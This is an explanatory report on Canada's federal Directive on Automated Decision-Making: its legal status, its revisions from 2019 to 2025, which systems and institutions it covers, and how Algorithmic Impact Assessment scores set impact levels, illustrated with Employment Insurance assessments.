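# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and its impact-level safeguards

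## What is the directive, and why was it written?

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for how Canada's federal departments use software, with or without artificial intelligence, to make decisions about people and businesses or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issued it in 2019, and the current version dates from 24 June 2025. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) maintains. The score assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards.

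The directive applies to any system that contributes to a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. For example, when a person applies online for a federal benefit, software might sort the file into a queue for simple or complex cases, using criteria it has worked out from earlier files, before an officer reads it and decides. TBS's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, lists this kind of sorting among the covered uses. Under the directive, the applicant is a client, and the grant or refusal is an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The sorting software is an automated decision system, a technology that assists or replaces human judgment. Some federal software does much more than sort files. Electronic SIN Automation, which appears in the OECD's *Canada's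 Directive on Automated Decision-making*, automates the approval of applications for Social Insurance Numbers and the issuing of the numbers, which residents need for work and for government benefits.

For the benefit queue, the department must complete an AIA and publish the results on the Open Government Portal before launch. TBS's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page dated May 2026, advises completing the questionnaire at the start of design and again when the system is ready. Mabkhout's *Directive* (2026), a lawyer's study of directives as a legal form, sets out further duties in the 2025 text. The department must tell applicants in plain language that a system takes part in the decision, and explain how and why the decision was reached. It must also test the data and the underlying model for unintended bias, monitor the results, train its staff and offer applicants every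 available way to challenge the outcome. The impact level determines how much notice, explanation and training the department owes.

### The institutions

The Treasury Board sets rules for how federal departments manage money, personnel and administration, and it also approves regulations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), a department since 1966, is the Board's administrative arm (TBS, 2025). The President of the Treasury Board is the minister responsible for it. Within TBS, the Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and oversees departments' compliance with the directive.

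A department's top official is its deputy head, usually a career public servant with the title of deputy minister. Assistant deputy ministers sit one rank below and run groups of programmes. The 2023 version of TBS's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the duties to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme that uses the system, or to another person named by the deputy head. The current AIA still records that assistant deputy minister's name. In the benefit example, responsibility for the sorting software therefore lies with the official who runs the benefit, rather than with the technicians who built the software or the company that sold it.

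### A directive compared with a statute and a regulation

A statute is a law that Parliament passes. A regulation is a set of detailed legal rules that ministers or other bodies make under a power that a statute gives them, and it can bind the public. A directive is an instruction from a superior authority to the officials under it. Mabkhout quotes a 1981 Federal Court of Appeal ruling in which Justice Le Dain described guidelines of this sort as lacking the force of law. They cannot limit a discretion that a statute grants or contradict a statute or regulation. But the government can adopt and change them quickly, and it sometimes tests a rule as a directive before making it a regulation.

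The Treasury Board issued the directive under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, the statute on the management of federal money and administration (TBS, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2021). Departments must follow it; a TBS consultation deck for the third review describes such directives as mandatory requirements for how federal organisations operate. Under the 2023 text, the Board could respond to a breach with any measure that the Act allowed and that it considered appropriate. Mabkhout notes that departments need the Board's approval to finance their operations, so the Board could in principle withhold money from one that ignored the rules. She questions how much this matters in practice, since somebody first has to decide to punish a breach.

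The directive binds officials but creates no duties for private companies and no direct rights for benefit applicants. Courts will normally consider it only when someone challenges a particular decision. Mabkhout therefore classes it as soft law, while accepting that it can shape what departments buy and build. This legal form makes the directive easier to update in a fast-moving field. TBS reviewed it four times between 2020 and 2025, and Parliament could hardly have revised a statute at that pace.

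### The ideas it takes from administrative law

According to TBS's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki, the directive is based on four principles of administrative law: transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. Administrative law is the set of rules on how officials may use their powers.

Legality means that an official may decide only within the powers the law gives them, and only on grounds relevant to the decision. Software can breach those limits without anyone intending it, as when a model trained on old files gives weight to an applicant's postal code even though the statute makes residence irrelevant. A department therefore has to consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept. TBS's guidance suggests that they confirm the programme has legal authority for the automation and check whether the system's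 rules and input data are relevant to the decision.

The directive requires publishing the AIA, giving notice and explaining decisions because accountability depends on transparency. Applicants who do not know that software ranked their files have no reason to ask about the ranking, and officials cannot properly answer for a ranking they cannot explain.

Procedural fairness concerns how officials reach a decision, and includes the chance to be heard and an impartial decision-maker. In the definition that TBS used in 2023, the degree of fairness the law requires "increases or decreases with the significance of that decision" and with its effect on rights and interests. Removing someone from the country, for example, requires far more process than refusing a weekend camping permit.

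The four impact levels apply the same idea to software. But while a judge weighs the stakes of one person's case after the event, a department filling in the AIA has to estimate them beforehand for everyone the system will affect. The whole system then gets a single level, even though the same delay may be a nuisance to one applicant and cause another to miss a rent payment.

Mabkhout finds that the directive does not fully fit with administrative law. It provides for no public comment process, which she connects to the right to be heard. TBS has instead surveyed stakeholders voluntarily when revising the text.

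### From a 2017 paper to the 2025 text

The directive began with a white paper that Michael Karlin, a TBS employee, published in the summer of 2017. It proposed seven principles for the government's use of AI and automated decision systems. That October, TBS assigned him to draft a rule, and he worked in the open with outside experts from several countries and disciplines. According to the version log in TBS's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés* (2018), the document became a directive in version 1.0, on 25 June 2018. Ten days earlier, the drafters had softened the explanation requirement for Levels III and IV from "all variables" to "variables", reasoning that case law would guide many of the decisions.

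The AIA was developed alongside the draft. In *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau presented the idea in 2018 to NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and asked researchers there for help. He was a Justice Department lawyer on assignment to TBS as an adviser on AI. He argued that a service people distrust fails however well the technology works. In an Ipsos poll from May 2018, only 22% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms in personnel decisions, 28% accepted AI in carrying out policies such as who may immigrate, and 30% accepted algorithms deciding who gets support such as employment insurance. These figures measure unease and do not show that automated decisions were worse than human ones, but Corriveau's argument did not depend on that.

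Corriveau proposed an electronic survey to replace the long written assessments that departments were used to. It would ask what the system did, what kind of decision it produced, how much discretion the decision involved and whether people could complain. The answers would give the system a level from 1 to 4, which would determine the requirements. Because the results would be public and in a standard form, researchers and civil society could compare systems across government. He acknowledged that TBS had tried two scoring methods and considered neither optimal.

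Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the directive on 4 March 2019. TBS's announcement, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), gave two purposes: better services through AI, and transparent and accountable use of it. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. It applies to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older systems they later change significantly.

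The first text called for a review every six months. According to Mabkhout, that schedule kept the directive under constant revision, strained the team in charge and left too little time to consult people properly. The interval is now two years. TBS's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out what each review was for:

- The first review (2020–21) strengthened transparency and quality assurance, clarified requirements and updated references to other policies. The 2021 text followed.
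- The second (2021–22) was for writing guidelines on how to interpret the requirements.
- The third (2022–23) widened the scope and added protections, and led to the 2023 text.
- The fourth (2024–25) aimed at better compliance, stronger protection for clients and a fuller assessment of impacts. It led to the 2025 text.

The third review expanded the directive's scope the most. Until 2023, the directive covered only services to people outside government. TBS's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. The amendments also required departments to publish the AIA and the findings of the peer review, an examination by qualified experts, before launching a system. They took effect on 25 April 2023, and departments had six months to bring new systems into compliance and a year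 for existing ones.

For the fourth review, TBS consulted on draft changes from November 2024 to January 2025. Mabkhout's account of the final text includes some of them. Departments must now approve the AIA as well as complete and publish it, and their testing and monitoring must cover human rights. The directive no longer defines artificial intelligence, so readers have to look for a definition in a separate policy. *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a vendor's guide by Button, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems, but that date appears in neither TBS's scope guide nor its AIA page.

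The questionnaire has changed along with the directive. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported that the TBS team regarded the questionnaire as a work in progress. In late 2024, it had 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce that risk. It now has 65 and 41.

### The four impact levels

Each level reflects how large a decision's likely impact is, how long it would last, and whether anyone could undo it. The short labels below are current, but the wording on reversibility and duration comes from the 2023 text. The examples are illustrative, since a real system's level depends on its AIA score.

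| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration (2023 text) | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief | Software turns down a request for a weekend camping permit, and the applicant can try again the next day. |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software flags a small grant application for extra documents, and the payment arrives some weeks late. |
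| III | High | Can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | Software recommends stopping a disability benefit. Back pay can restore the money later, but perhaps not the home that the person lost meanwhile. |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Software assesses the danger a person would face if Canada removed them to another country, and underestimates it. |

Mabkhout describes Levels I and IV of the 2025 text in much the same terms, with reversible and brief effects at Level I and irreversible and permanent effects at Level IV. The 2021 text listed four things that a decision might affect: the rights of individuals or communities, their health or well-being, their economic interests, and the sustainability of an ecosystem. According to Mabkhout, the current list also includes people's equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. That addition matters for systems such as facial recognition,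 which can intrude on people without harming their health or finances.

These descriptions are generalisations about what decisions at each level will "often" lead to. The total AIA score determines a system's level, not the department's view of which description fits best. TBS counts reversibility and duration alongside many other factors, including the context in which the system operates and the risks in its data. A system that supports an irreversible decision can therefore fall below Level IV if the other answers score low.

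## Which systems must comply, and which are left out?

The directive applies only to systems that pass five tests, which TBS sets out in its June 2025 scope guide:

- A federal department uses the system.
- The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
- It makes or supports an administrative decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, meaning that it is in use and affects real clients.

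A system that fails any one of these tests does not need an AIA, even if its effects are serious. Federal rules on privacy, security and information management still apply to it, and TBS suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily.

Much federal AI falls outside the tests. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025) lists examples from across government. Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses AI to detect marine mammals in aerial, drone and satellite images, and Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada has a search tool for farming information. Neither system is used to make decisions about a particular person or business. The immigration department, also on the list, uses automation to sort applications and to find some applicants eligible, which is the kind of work the directive was written for.

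### Which institutions the directive covers

The directive covers the departments listed in Schedules I, I.1 and II of the Financial Administration Act, about 97 institutions. Button notes that it does not formally bind provincial or municipal governments.

Some federal bodies fall outside the directive because of their founding statutes. The most important is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects income tax and pays benefits such as the Canada Child Benefit. TBS attributes the agency's exclusion to subsection 30(2) of the Canada Revenue Agency Act, which frees it from Treasury Board requirements on matters that the Act leaves to the agency itself. The directive therefore does not require the agency to complete an AIA, give notice or explain its decisions. Any limits on how it automates have to come from its own policies, tax and benefit law, or general statutes such as the Privacy Act.

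Whether a system must comply depends on who runs the programme and has little to do with what is at stake. Employment and Social Development Canada, which handles employment insurance claims, must comply when software helps to decide a claim. The Canada Revenue Agency does not have to comply when software helps to decide whether a family keeps its child benefit, although the family may need the money as badly as someone claiming employment insurance.

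Invest in Canada Hub, a small agency that promotes foreign investment, has a similar exemption under subsection 8(2) of the Invest in Canada Act. Its exemption matters much less because it makes far fewer decisions about individuals.

The Canadian Armed Forces are also excluded, because they do not meet the Financial Administration Act's definition of a department. National Defence, the civilian department that works alongside them, is listed in Schedule I and must comply. The same screening tool could therefore need an AIA when National Defence uses it to choose civilian staff, but not when the Forces use it to choose recruits. The exclusion also covers anything the Forces automate in military operations, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

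### Old systems and significant changes

Software that a department already had before 1 April 2020 stays outside the directive until the department significantly modifies it. From then on, the department must treat it as a new system. TBS counts the following changes as significant:

- upgrading what the system can analyse or do
- changing the population of clients it affects
- using it for a related service or a different one, including when one department gives it to another.

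An older system does not have to comply just because it receives routine maintenance or security patches, or moves unchanged to cloud hosting. Suppose a department has screened grant applications with a fixed set of rules since 2016. It can keep doing so indefinitely without an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, even if it patches the software every month. It has to comply if it adds a machine-learning score for fraud risk or starts using the same rules for loans.

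Retraining is harder to classify. Departments retrain a model on newer data, usually to change some of its outputs. TBS exempts retraining that "does not significantly impact" the system's analytical capabilities or functioning, but gives no threshold for significance. A department could retrain an old model several times, with a small effect each time, and end up with quite different results for some groups of applicants. The department itself judges whether that amounts to a significant modification.

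When a department significantly modifies a system that already falls under the directive, it must complete an updated Algorithmic Impact Assessment to see whether new requirements apply. It may also have to revise its privacy and security assessments, its legal advice and its Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a project affects different groups of people.

### Administrative decisions, including partly automated ones

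The third test is whether the system contributes to an administrative decision. Besides decisions on benefits, permits and entry to Canada, TBS's examples include approving a drug for sale and launching an investigation into someone's conduct. The client can be a business, a federal employee or a foreign national living abroad, such as a visa applicant who has never been to Canada.

The directive does not cover policy decisions, because they do not directly affect a particular client's rights, privileges or interests. A model that estimates whether one person receiving a disability benefit is still disabled supports an administrative decision, but a model that forecasts the cost of raising the benefit supports a policy decision and needs no AIA, even though the new rate will reach every recipient. The exclusion therefore leaves out some uses of AI that affect very large numbers of people.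 Research, programme evaluation and brainstorming are excluded for the same reason. TBS tells departments to ask their lawyers about doubtful cases.

The directive covers systems that contribute to a decision, even if they don't make the final one. TBS counts a decision as partly automated whenever a system gives an officer information, makes an assessment that influences the officer, or settles one step in a series. This includes systems that produce a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. It also includes software that matches records about a person from several databases, including by "fuzzy matching", which links entries that are similar but not identical.

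This breadth prevents a department from skipping the AIA by keeping an officer at the end of the process and calling the software a mere aid. Software that only assists an officer can still determine the outcome. For example, if a machine-written summary leaves out the medical letter that supports a claim, the officer may refuse the claim without knowing the letter exists.

### Judgment and clear legal rules

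The directive covers systems that assist or replace human judgment, discretion or critical thought, whether they use a short list of rules or generative AI. TBS treats simple software as covered if it relies on criteria that officials developed from their own experience or that the software generated. Software that only performs calculations, or applies straightforward criteria set out in a law or regulation, is not covered. For example, if a regulation limits a programme to people aged 18 or over, software that rejects younger applicants is not covered.

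These pairs, drawn from TBS's own examples, show where the line falls between similar pieces of software:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria that the machine defined | Sorting applications by age or province of residence under a rule in legislation |
| Summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues |
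| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Calculating a cost from published prices and formulas |
| Screening résumés to choose candidates for interview | Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field |

Oddly, the test can exclude software that refuses an applicant outright, with no officer involved, if it applies a clear statutory rule, while covering software that only prepares a summary for an officer. One argument for this is that when Parliament has fixed the rule, nobody had any discretion to hand over to a machine, and the refused applicant can check the rule against the facts. But programmers can still code a clear rule wrongly, and the information on file, such as a date of birth, may be wrong too. The directive's testing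 and monitoring duties would help catch such errors, but they do not apply to the excluded software.

People can disagree about whether a rule is clear. "Living together in a conjugal relationship" needs interpretation, unlike "aged 18 or over". Terms such as "resident in the province" fall in between. TBS treats this one as a rule that needs no judgment, though it may be hard to apply to people who move often or live in two places.

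### Pilots and research

The last test excludes systems that a department uses only for research and experimentation. TBS says the exclusion is meant to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging departments from exploring new technology. Running a model on sample data is exempt, and so is trying it in a test environment where the results aren't used in decisions about real clients.

If one regional office pilots a sorting model on live applications and its officers use the results, the model is in production, even if the pilot is small or the department calls it beta testing. The department must therefore meet the directive's requirements before the pilot starts.

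TBS recently reworded this test. In the June 2024 edition of the TBS guide, systems were in production when they were "performing their intended purpose on client information in the real world". Under the 2025 edition, a system counts as in production once a department is using it and it affects real clients, which matches a definition proposed for the directive in TBS's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The change matters for silent trials, in which a model scores real applications but no officer sees the scores. Under the older wording, a department might have had to treat such a trial as production, since the model was doing its intended job on real clients' information. Under the current wording, the trial seems to be exempt until the scores start to influence a decision. Departments can therefore compare a model with human officers on current cases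 before completing an AIA.

### National security systems

National security systems fall outside the directive under section 6.3 of the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader Treasury Board policy to which the directive belongs. TBS says these systems vary in their levels of risk and classification, and that its direction on them is still evolving.

TBS still asks departments that use these systems in administrative decisions to meet as many of the requirements as they can without harming national security. A department might withhold a notice that would reveal sensitive information, but still test for bias and monitor the results. TBS adds that departments can sometimes publish an AIA for such a system, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid releasing sensitive information.

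All of this is advice, so a department could ignore it without breaching the directive. Excluding national security systems removes guaranteed safeguards, and much of the public record, from a field in which people often cannot learn why an official acted against them. Security screening of federal employees has been within scope since 2023, but the exclusion still applies to any screening tool that counts as a national security system.

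### Asking for an exception

A department whose system passes all five tests can still ask to be excused from particular requirements. The request goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a committee that reviews departments' technology plans. According to TBS, the department must:

1. identify the requirement that it cannot meet
2. write a rationale explaining why
3. get approval from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and from the department's chief information officer
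4. email the request to the board.

The procedure considers exceptions one requirement at a time, so a department that cannot publish its peer review, for example, would still have to complete the AIA and meet every other requirement. A senior official must also sign the reasons for the exception. The guide does not give criteria for the board's decision or tell departments to publish the exceptions they receive, so a client reading it could not tell whether a department had been excused from explaining a refusal.

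The procedure is based on a companion instrument, the Directive on Service and Digital, and TBS's guide cites subsections 4.1.1.2 and 4.1.1.2.3 for it. Those numbers may be out of date because TBS's August 2025 announcement, *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital and the Directive*, introduced new numbering.

### The 2023 extension to internal services

Until 2023, the directive left out the government's own employees and job applicants, an exclusion that TBS staff had doubts about early on. Reevely (2021), in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, reported on an unpublished draft review from March 2021 that his news outlet obtained through an access-to-information request. The draft criticised the omission of hiring, promotions, performance reviews and security monitoring. One case behind the criticism was a diversity recruitment campaign at National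 Defence that used two AI-driven services to help find candidates.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Reevely that she had seen the gap as a problem from the beginning. The government had promised fairness and governance for automated decisions about people outside it, but not for those about its own employees. "And how does that make any sense," she asked. She welcomed the plan to widen the scope, but noted that the draft reviewed the directive's wording and had no data on how it was working. Only two systems had completed an assessment by then.

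In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, from spring 2022, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies argued that the directive had no good reason to exclude decisions on staffing and pay, because these can have enough legal significance to count as administrative decisions. They cited Amazon's experimental hiring system, which learned to mark down qualifications associated with women after being trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Other governments had begun to act, including New York City, where a law required employers to audit hiring tools for bias and to tell candidates about them.

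Their second complaint was about the word "recommend". At the time, the directive applied to systems used to "recommend or make" an administrative decision, and some departments took this to mean that the rules applied only if a system played a large part in the decision. Bitar and colleagues wrote that the intent had always been to cover any system that could influence the outcome, even one that only recognised text in a client's documents. They suggested replacing "recommend" with a broader word such as "support".

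TBS's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* listed both points first among its 12 recommendations, and the 2023 text adopted them, replacing "recommend" with a reference to making "a related assessment about a client". The extension to internal services does not cover everything government does internally. Bitar and colleagues expected most services between departments, such as email and data centres, to stay outside the directive because they do not concern individual employees. A model that forecasts how much fuel fishery patrol boats will need, one of Reevely's examples of internal AI, also remains outside because it makes no administrative decision.

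The wider wording may matter more for policing. Canadian police had used a face-matching tool from the American company Clearview AI, and the 2021 draft noted that the directive would not have covered it because the tool itself made no decisions. That argument would be much weaker now, because TBS lists using facial recognition to single people out for extra scrutiny as a covered activity and classes launching an investigation as an administrative decision. A federal department that used such a tool to choose whom to investigate would probably have to comply, unless the tool counted as a national security system.

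### The 2025 text and the Agents of Parliament

The directive's 2023 text also exempted Agents of Parliament, independent officers who report to Parliament instead of to a minister. TBS lists seven: the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer, the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, and the commissioners for lobbying, official languages, information and privacy. In the fourth review, TBS proposed deleting this exemption to protect more clients.

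The Treasury Board appears to have accepted the proposal. The 2024 edition of the guide listed Agents of Parliament among the excluded institutions, citing section 9.1.1 of the directive. The 2025 edition, dated the same day as the new directive, drops that sentence but keeps the ones on the Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because it comes from guidance rather than the directive itself. Both editions give the same figure of about 97 institutions, so the figure doesn't help show whether the exclusion was removed.

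If the exemption has been removed, then the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, for example, would need an AIA before it used software to rank the complaints it receives. The Treasury Board could make this change alone because the exemption existed only in its own directive. Bringing in the Canada Revenue Agency would be harder because a directive cannot override a statute. Parliament would have to amend the agency's Act, or the agency would have to adopt the requirements voluntarily. The 2023 text allowed for voluntary adoption through agreements between TBS and agencies, Crown corporations or Agents of Parliament. The November 2024 draft would have replaced the provision for these agreements with a sentence encouraging bodies outside the directive to follow it as good practice.

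## How is a system's impact level calculated?

Most of the multiple-choice answers in the AIA carry points. Points for risk add up to a raw impact score, and points for measures that manage the risk add up to a separate mitigation score. The current score is the raw score, minus 15% if the mitigation score is high enough. The system's level depends on the current score as a percentage of the maximum raw score.

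### The questions and their points

The risk questions on the current form are worth at most 169 points. The form it replaced, which TBS kept available until 31 December 2025, had a maximum of 126. Most published assessments discussed below used the older form, so their risk points are out of 126.

| Risk area | Earlier form: questions | Earlier form: maximum points | Current form: questions | Current form: maximum points |
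|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 | 27 | 10 | 22 |
| System | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 10 | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 51 | 126 | 65 | 169 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the new questions as of spring 2025. The project area covers matters such as public scrutiny, service to disadvantaged groups and the risk that fraudsters will exploit the system. The system area covers who built the software, who is accountable for it, and whether staff could work without it during a long outage. In the algorithm area, the department states whether the method is secret or hard to explain, whether it keeps learning in use, and whether it relies on protected characteristics such as race or on proxies for them.

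Data is the largest area in both versions. On the earlier form, a system gained four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. These features make privacy breaches and errors more likely, but they are weak indicators of how a wrong decision would affect a client.

The kind of decision has little effect on the score. The decision area has one scored question, which lists eight boxes ranging from social assistance to law enforcement and is worth at most eight points. This suggests that each box adds one point, as the boxes for social assistance and immigration services did on the earlier form. If so, software that helps investigate crimes would get the same point as software that issues fishing licences, and any difference in their scores would have to come from other questions.

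Two TBS officials, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, told Kaye in 2024 that TBS sets the points for a question by judging how much it matters relative to the others. The weights are expert judgments, and other experts could reasonably choose different ones. Anyone can inspect them in the Government of Canada's public code for the tool, where each answer's label ends in its weight, so choosing an answer labelled "item1-3" adds three points.

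Another 41 questions cover mitigation. They ask whether the department consulted the people affected, tested its data for bias, kept an audit trail, set up a way to challenge decisions and assessed the privacy risks. TBS gives the maximum mitigation score as 75 points. Consultation is worth up to 10 points on the current form, compared with 2 on the earlier one.

### From points to a level

Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers 76% or more.

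If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. At 80% or above, the current score is 15% lower than the raw score. For example, if the maximum is 75, a department that scores 59 on mitigation gets no deduction, while one that scores 60 gets the full 15%.

For example, a raw score of 95 is 56% of 169, which makes a system Level III. If the department reaches the mitigation threshold, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system becomes Level II. The table gives the raw scores that clearly belong to each level on the current form.

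| Level | Percentage band | Raw score without the deduction | Raw score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | 0–42 | 0–49 |
| II | 26–50% | 44–84 | 52–99 |
| III | 51–75% | 87–126 | 102–149 |
| IV | 76–100% | 129–169 | 152–169 |

A few scores are missing from the table because TBS gives the bands in whole percentages and states no rounding rule. A raw score of 85 is 50.3% and one of 86 is 50.9%, so both fall between Levels II and III. Scores of 43, 127 and 128 fall into similar gaps. Level III therefore starts at 85, 86 or 87 points, depending on how the software rounds. The difference is small, but it could substantially change which safeguards are required for a system in one of these gaps.

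The deduction can lower a system by one level at most. Because it is 15% of the score, it matters most near the top of the scale. It raises the number of points needed to reach Level IV from about 129 to about 152, which is 90% of the points available.

### The weight of reversibility

Two questions deal directly with whether anyone can undo the harm: "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" and "How long could impacts from the decision last?" Each offers four answers. The points below are for version 0.10.0, the last release of the earlier form for which this report gives departments' results.

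| Reversibility | Duration | Points (version 0.10.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Most likely brief | 1 |
| Likely reversible | Some impacts last months, and a few may last longer | 2 |
| Difficult to reverse | Can last years | 3 (inferred) |
| Irreversible | Mostly perpetual | 4 (inferred) |

Published assessments confirm one point for "reversible", one for "brief" and two for impacts that last months. The points for the highest answers are inferred from the impact area's maximum, which TBS gave as 42. The area had seven questions with four-step scales. If the highest answer on each was worth 4 points, they would contribute 28. Full automation would add another 4, and the remaining scored questions were worth 10, for a total of 42. Other combinations could also reach 42, but this is the simplest that fits the known answers.

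Under these weights, changing a decision from reversible to irreversible added three points out of 126. Connecting the software to another IT system added four points, as did having one part of a department use software that another part had built.

A system could get the worst possible answer to every impact question and still be rated Level II, "moderate impact", if it scored nothing elsewhere. Its decisions would be irreversible and perpetual, it would make them without an officer, and it would have very high impacts on rights, health, dignity and income. It would score the maximum of 52 points for the impact area, which is 31% of 169. The weights of individual questions on the current form may be different, but this example uses only the maximum for the whole area.

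The same system would need about 35 more points from the other five areas to reach Level III. It would need about 77 of the 117 points available in those areas to reach Level IV, or about 100 with the mitigation deduction. Any real system would score some of these points, if only because it uses personal data. But software that is simple, built in-house, easy to explain and fed from one database would score few. If such software helped decide whether Canada should remove someone to a country where they might be killed, it could quite plausibly be rated Level II or III.

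Conversely, an opaque system with messy data and powerful connections to other databases could reach Level III even if the decisions it supported were fairly minor, because the areas other than impact add up to 69% of the total.

There is a reasonable argument for this weighting. The AIA grades an automation project, severity is only part of risk, and a short list of well-understood rules is less likely to go wrong than a model nobody can explain. But risk assessors often multiply severity by likelihood, while the AIA adds the two together with many other factors, so a low score for data can offset the severity of a permanent mistake. One remedy would be a minimum impact level for any system that supports an irreversible decision, which TBS's scoring rules do not include.

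TBS has made its description of impact levels more accurate. In its guidance for the earlier form, TBS wrote that the levels "are distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration", but the calculation never supported this. TBS now writes only that levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility.

Several 2025 changes to the questions bear on irreversible harm. Departments used to estimate how long impacts "will" last and what they "will likely be". They now estimate how long impacts "could" last and what they "may be", which encourages them to consider a rare disaster as well as the usual outcome. A new question covers the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. But the spring 2025 list drops a yes-or-no question, worth four points, about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high.

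### A worked example from Employment Insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada pays Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. It recalculates a claim when new information arrives, such as another record of the claimant's work from an employer. These recalculations have produced about 300,000 items of work a year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

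To reduce the backlog, the department built a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the items with no predicted change, and officers can concentrate on the rest. The department released the assessment on 16 April 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

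Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model list the points beside each answer, so anyone can add them up:

| Risk area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient |
| System and algorithm | 0 | The department described the method as neither secret nor hard to explain |
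| Decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2), plus the lowest answer on each of the seven four-step scales |
| Data | 18 | Personal information (4) and its use in decisions about the same people (2), several sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), and four smaller items |
| Total | 30 | |

The department used version 0.10.0, which has a maximum score of 126. The model scored 30, or 23.8% of the maximum, which puts it at Level I. It scored 29 out of 46 (63%) on mitigation, below the 37 needed for the deduction, so its current score stayed at 30. The department had consulted only inside government and had not analysed how the data might affect different groups of people. It acknowledged that the system could not produce reasons for its outputs.

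Three-fifths of the points came from the data area. The effect on claimants accounted for at most nine points, two of them for the type of automation. If the model's decisions were irreversible and perpetual, and had very high impacts on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, the score would rise by 21 points under the inferred weights. The total would then be 51, or 40%, and the system would move up one level, to Level II.

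The actual stakes were much lower, though not trivial. The department reported that the model identified claims with no change at a rate of 90%. In the worst case, it closed an item when the claimant was owed more money. In an assessment of an earlier, very similar model, the department had estimated the loss in such cases at a median of $300 and an average of $900. It rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact" in both assessments. Neither the error rate nor the dollar figure affects the score, because only the ticked boxes carry points.

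The department also planned random manual checks on closed items, and officers would do the recalculation if a claimant asked about the file. These measures support the answer "reversible", at least for people who realise that something may be wrong.

### Two levels for nearly the same model

Two teams could test the AIA's reliability by scoring the same system separately and comparing the results, but no such test appears to have been published. The two Employment Insurance assessments come fairly close by accident, although the same employee completed both. Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* used version 0.9.1 of the form and covered a one-time sorting of old claims into the same three categories.

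| | Earlier assessment (0.9.1) | Later assessment (0.10.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes (3) | No (0) |
| Links to other IT systems? | No (0) | Yes (4) |
| Role of the system | Replaces a human decision (3) | Partial automation (2) |
| Consequence of not deploying | Not scored | Slow or inefficient service (2) |
| Impact on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Not scored | Little to none (1) |
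| Raw score | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | II | I |

The impact level fell even though the raw score rose, partly because the form changed. If version 0.9.1 used the same percentage bands, its maximum score must have been below 108, so each point counted for more. Because the same score can mean different things in different versions, researchers have to compare old and new assessments by percentage.

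The rest of the difference comes from the department's answers. If it had again answered "yes" to the question about public scrutiny, the later score would have been 33 out of 126, or 26%, which is Level II. That answer determined whether the department owed the outside review and public notice that the form then listed for Level II but not for Level I. Some differences may be legitimate because the earlier project was a one-time exercise. But it is hard to see why Employment Insurance would have attracted less scrutiny the second time, and the department did not have to explain that answer.

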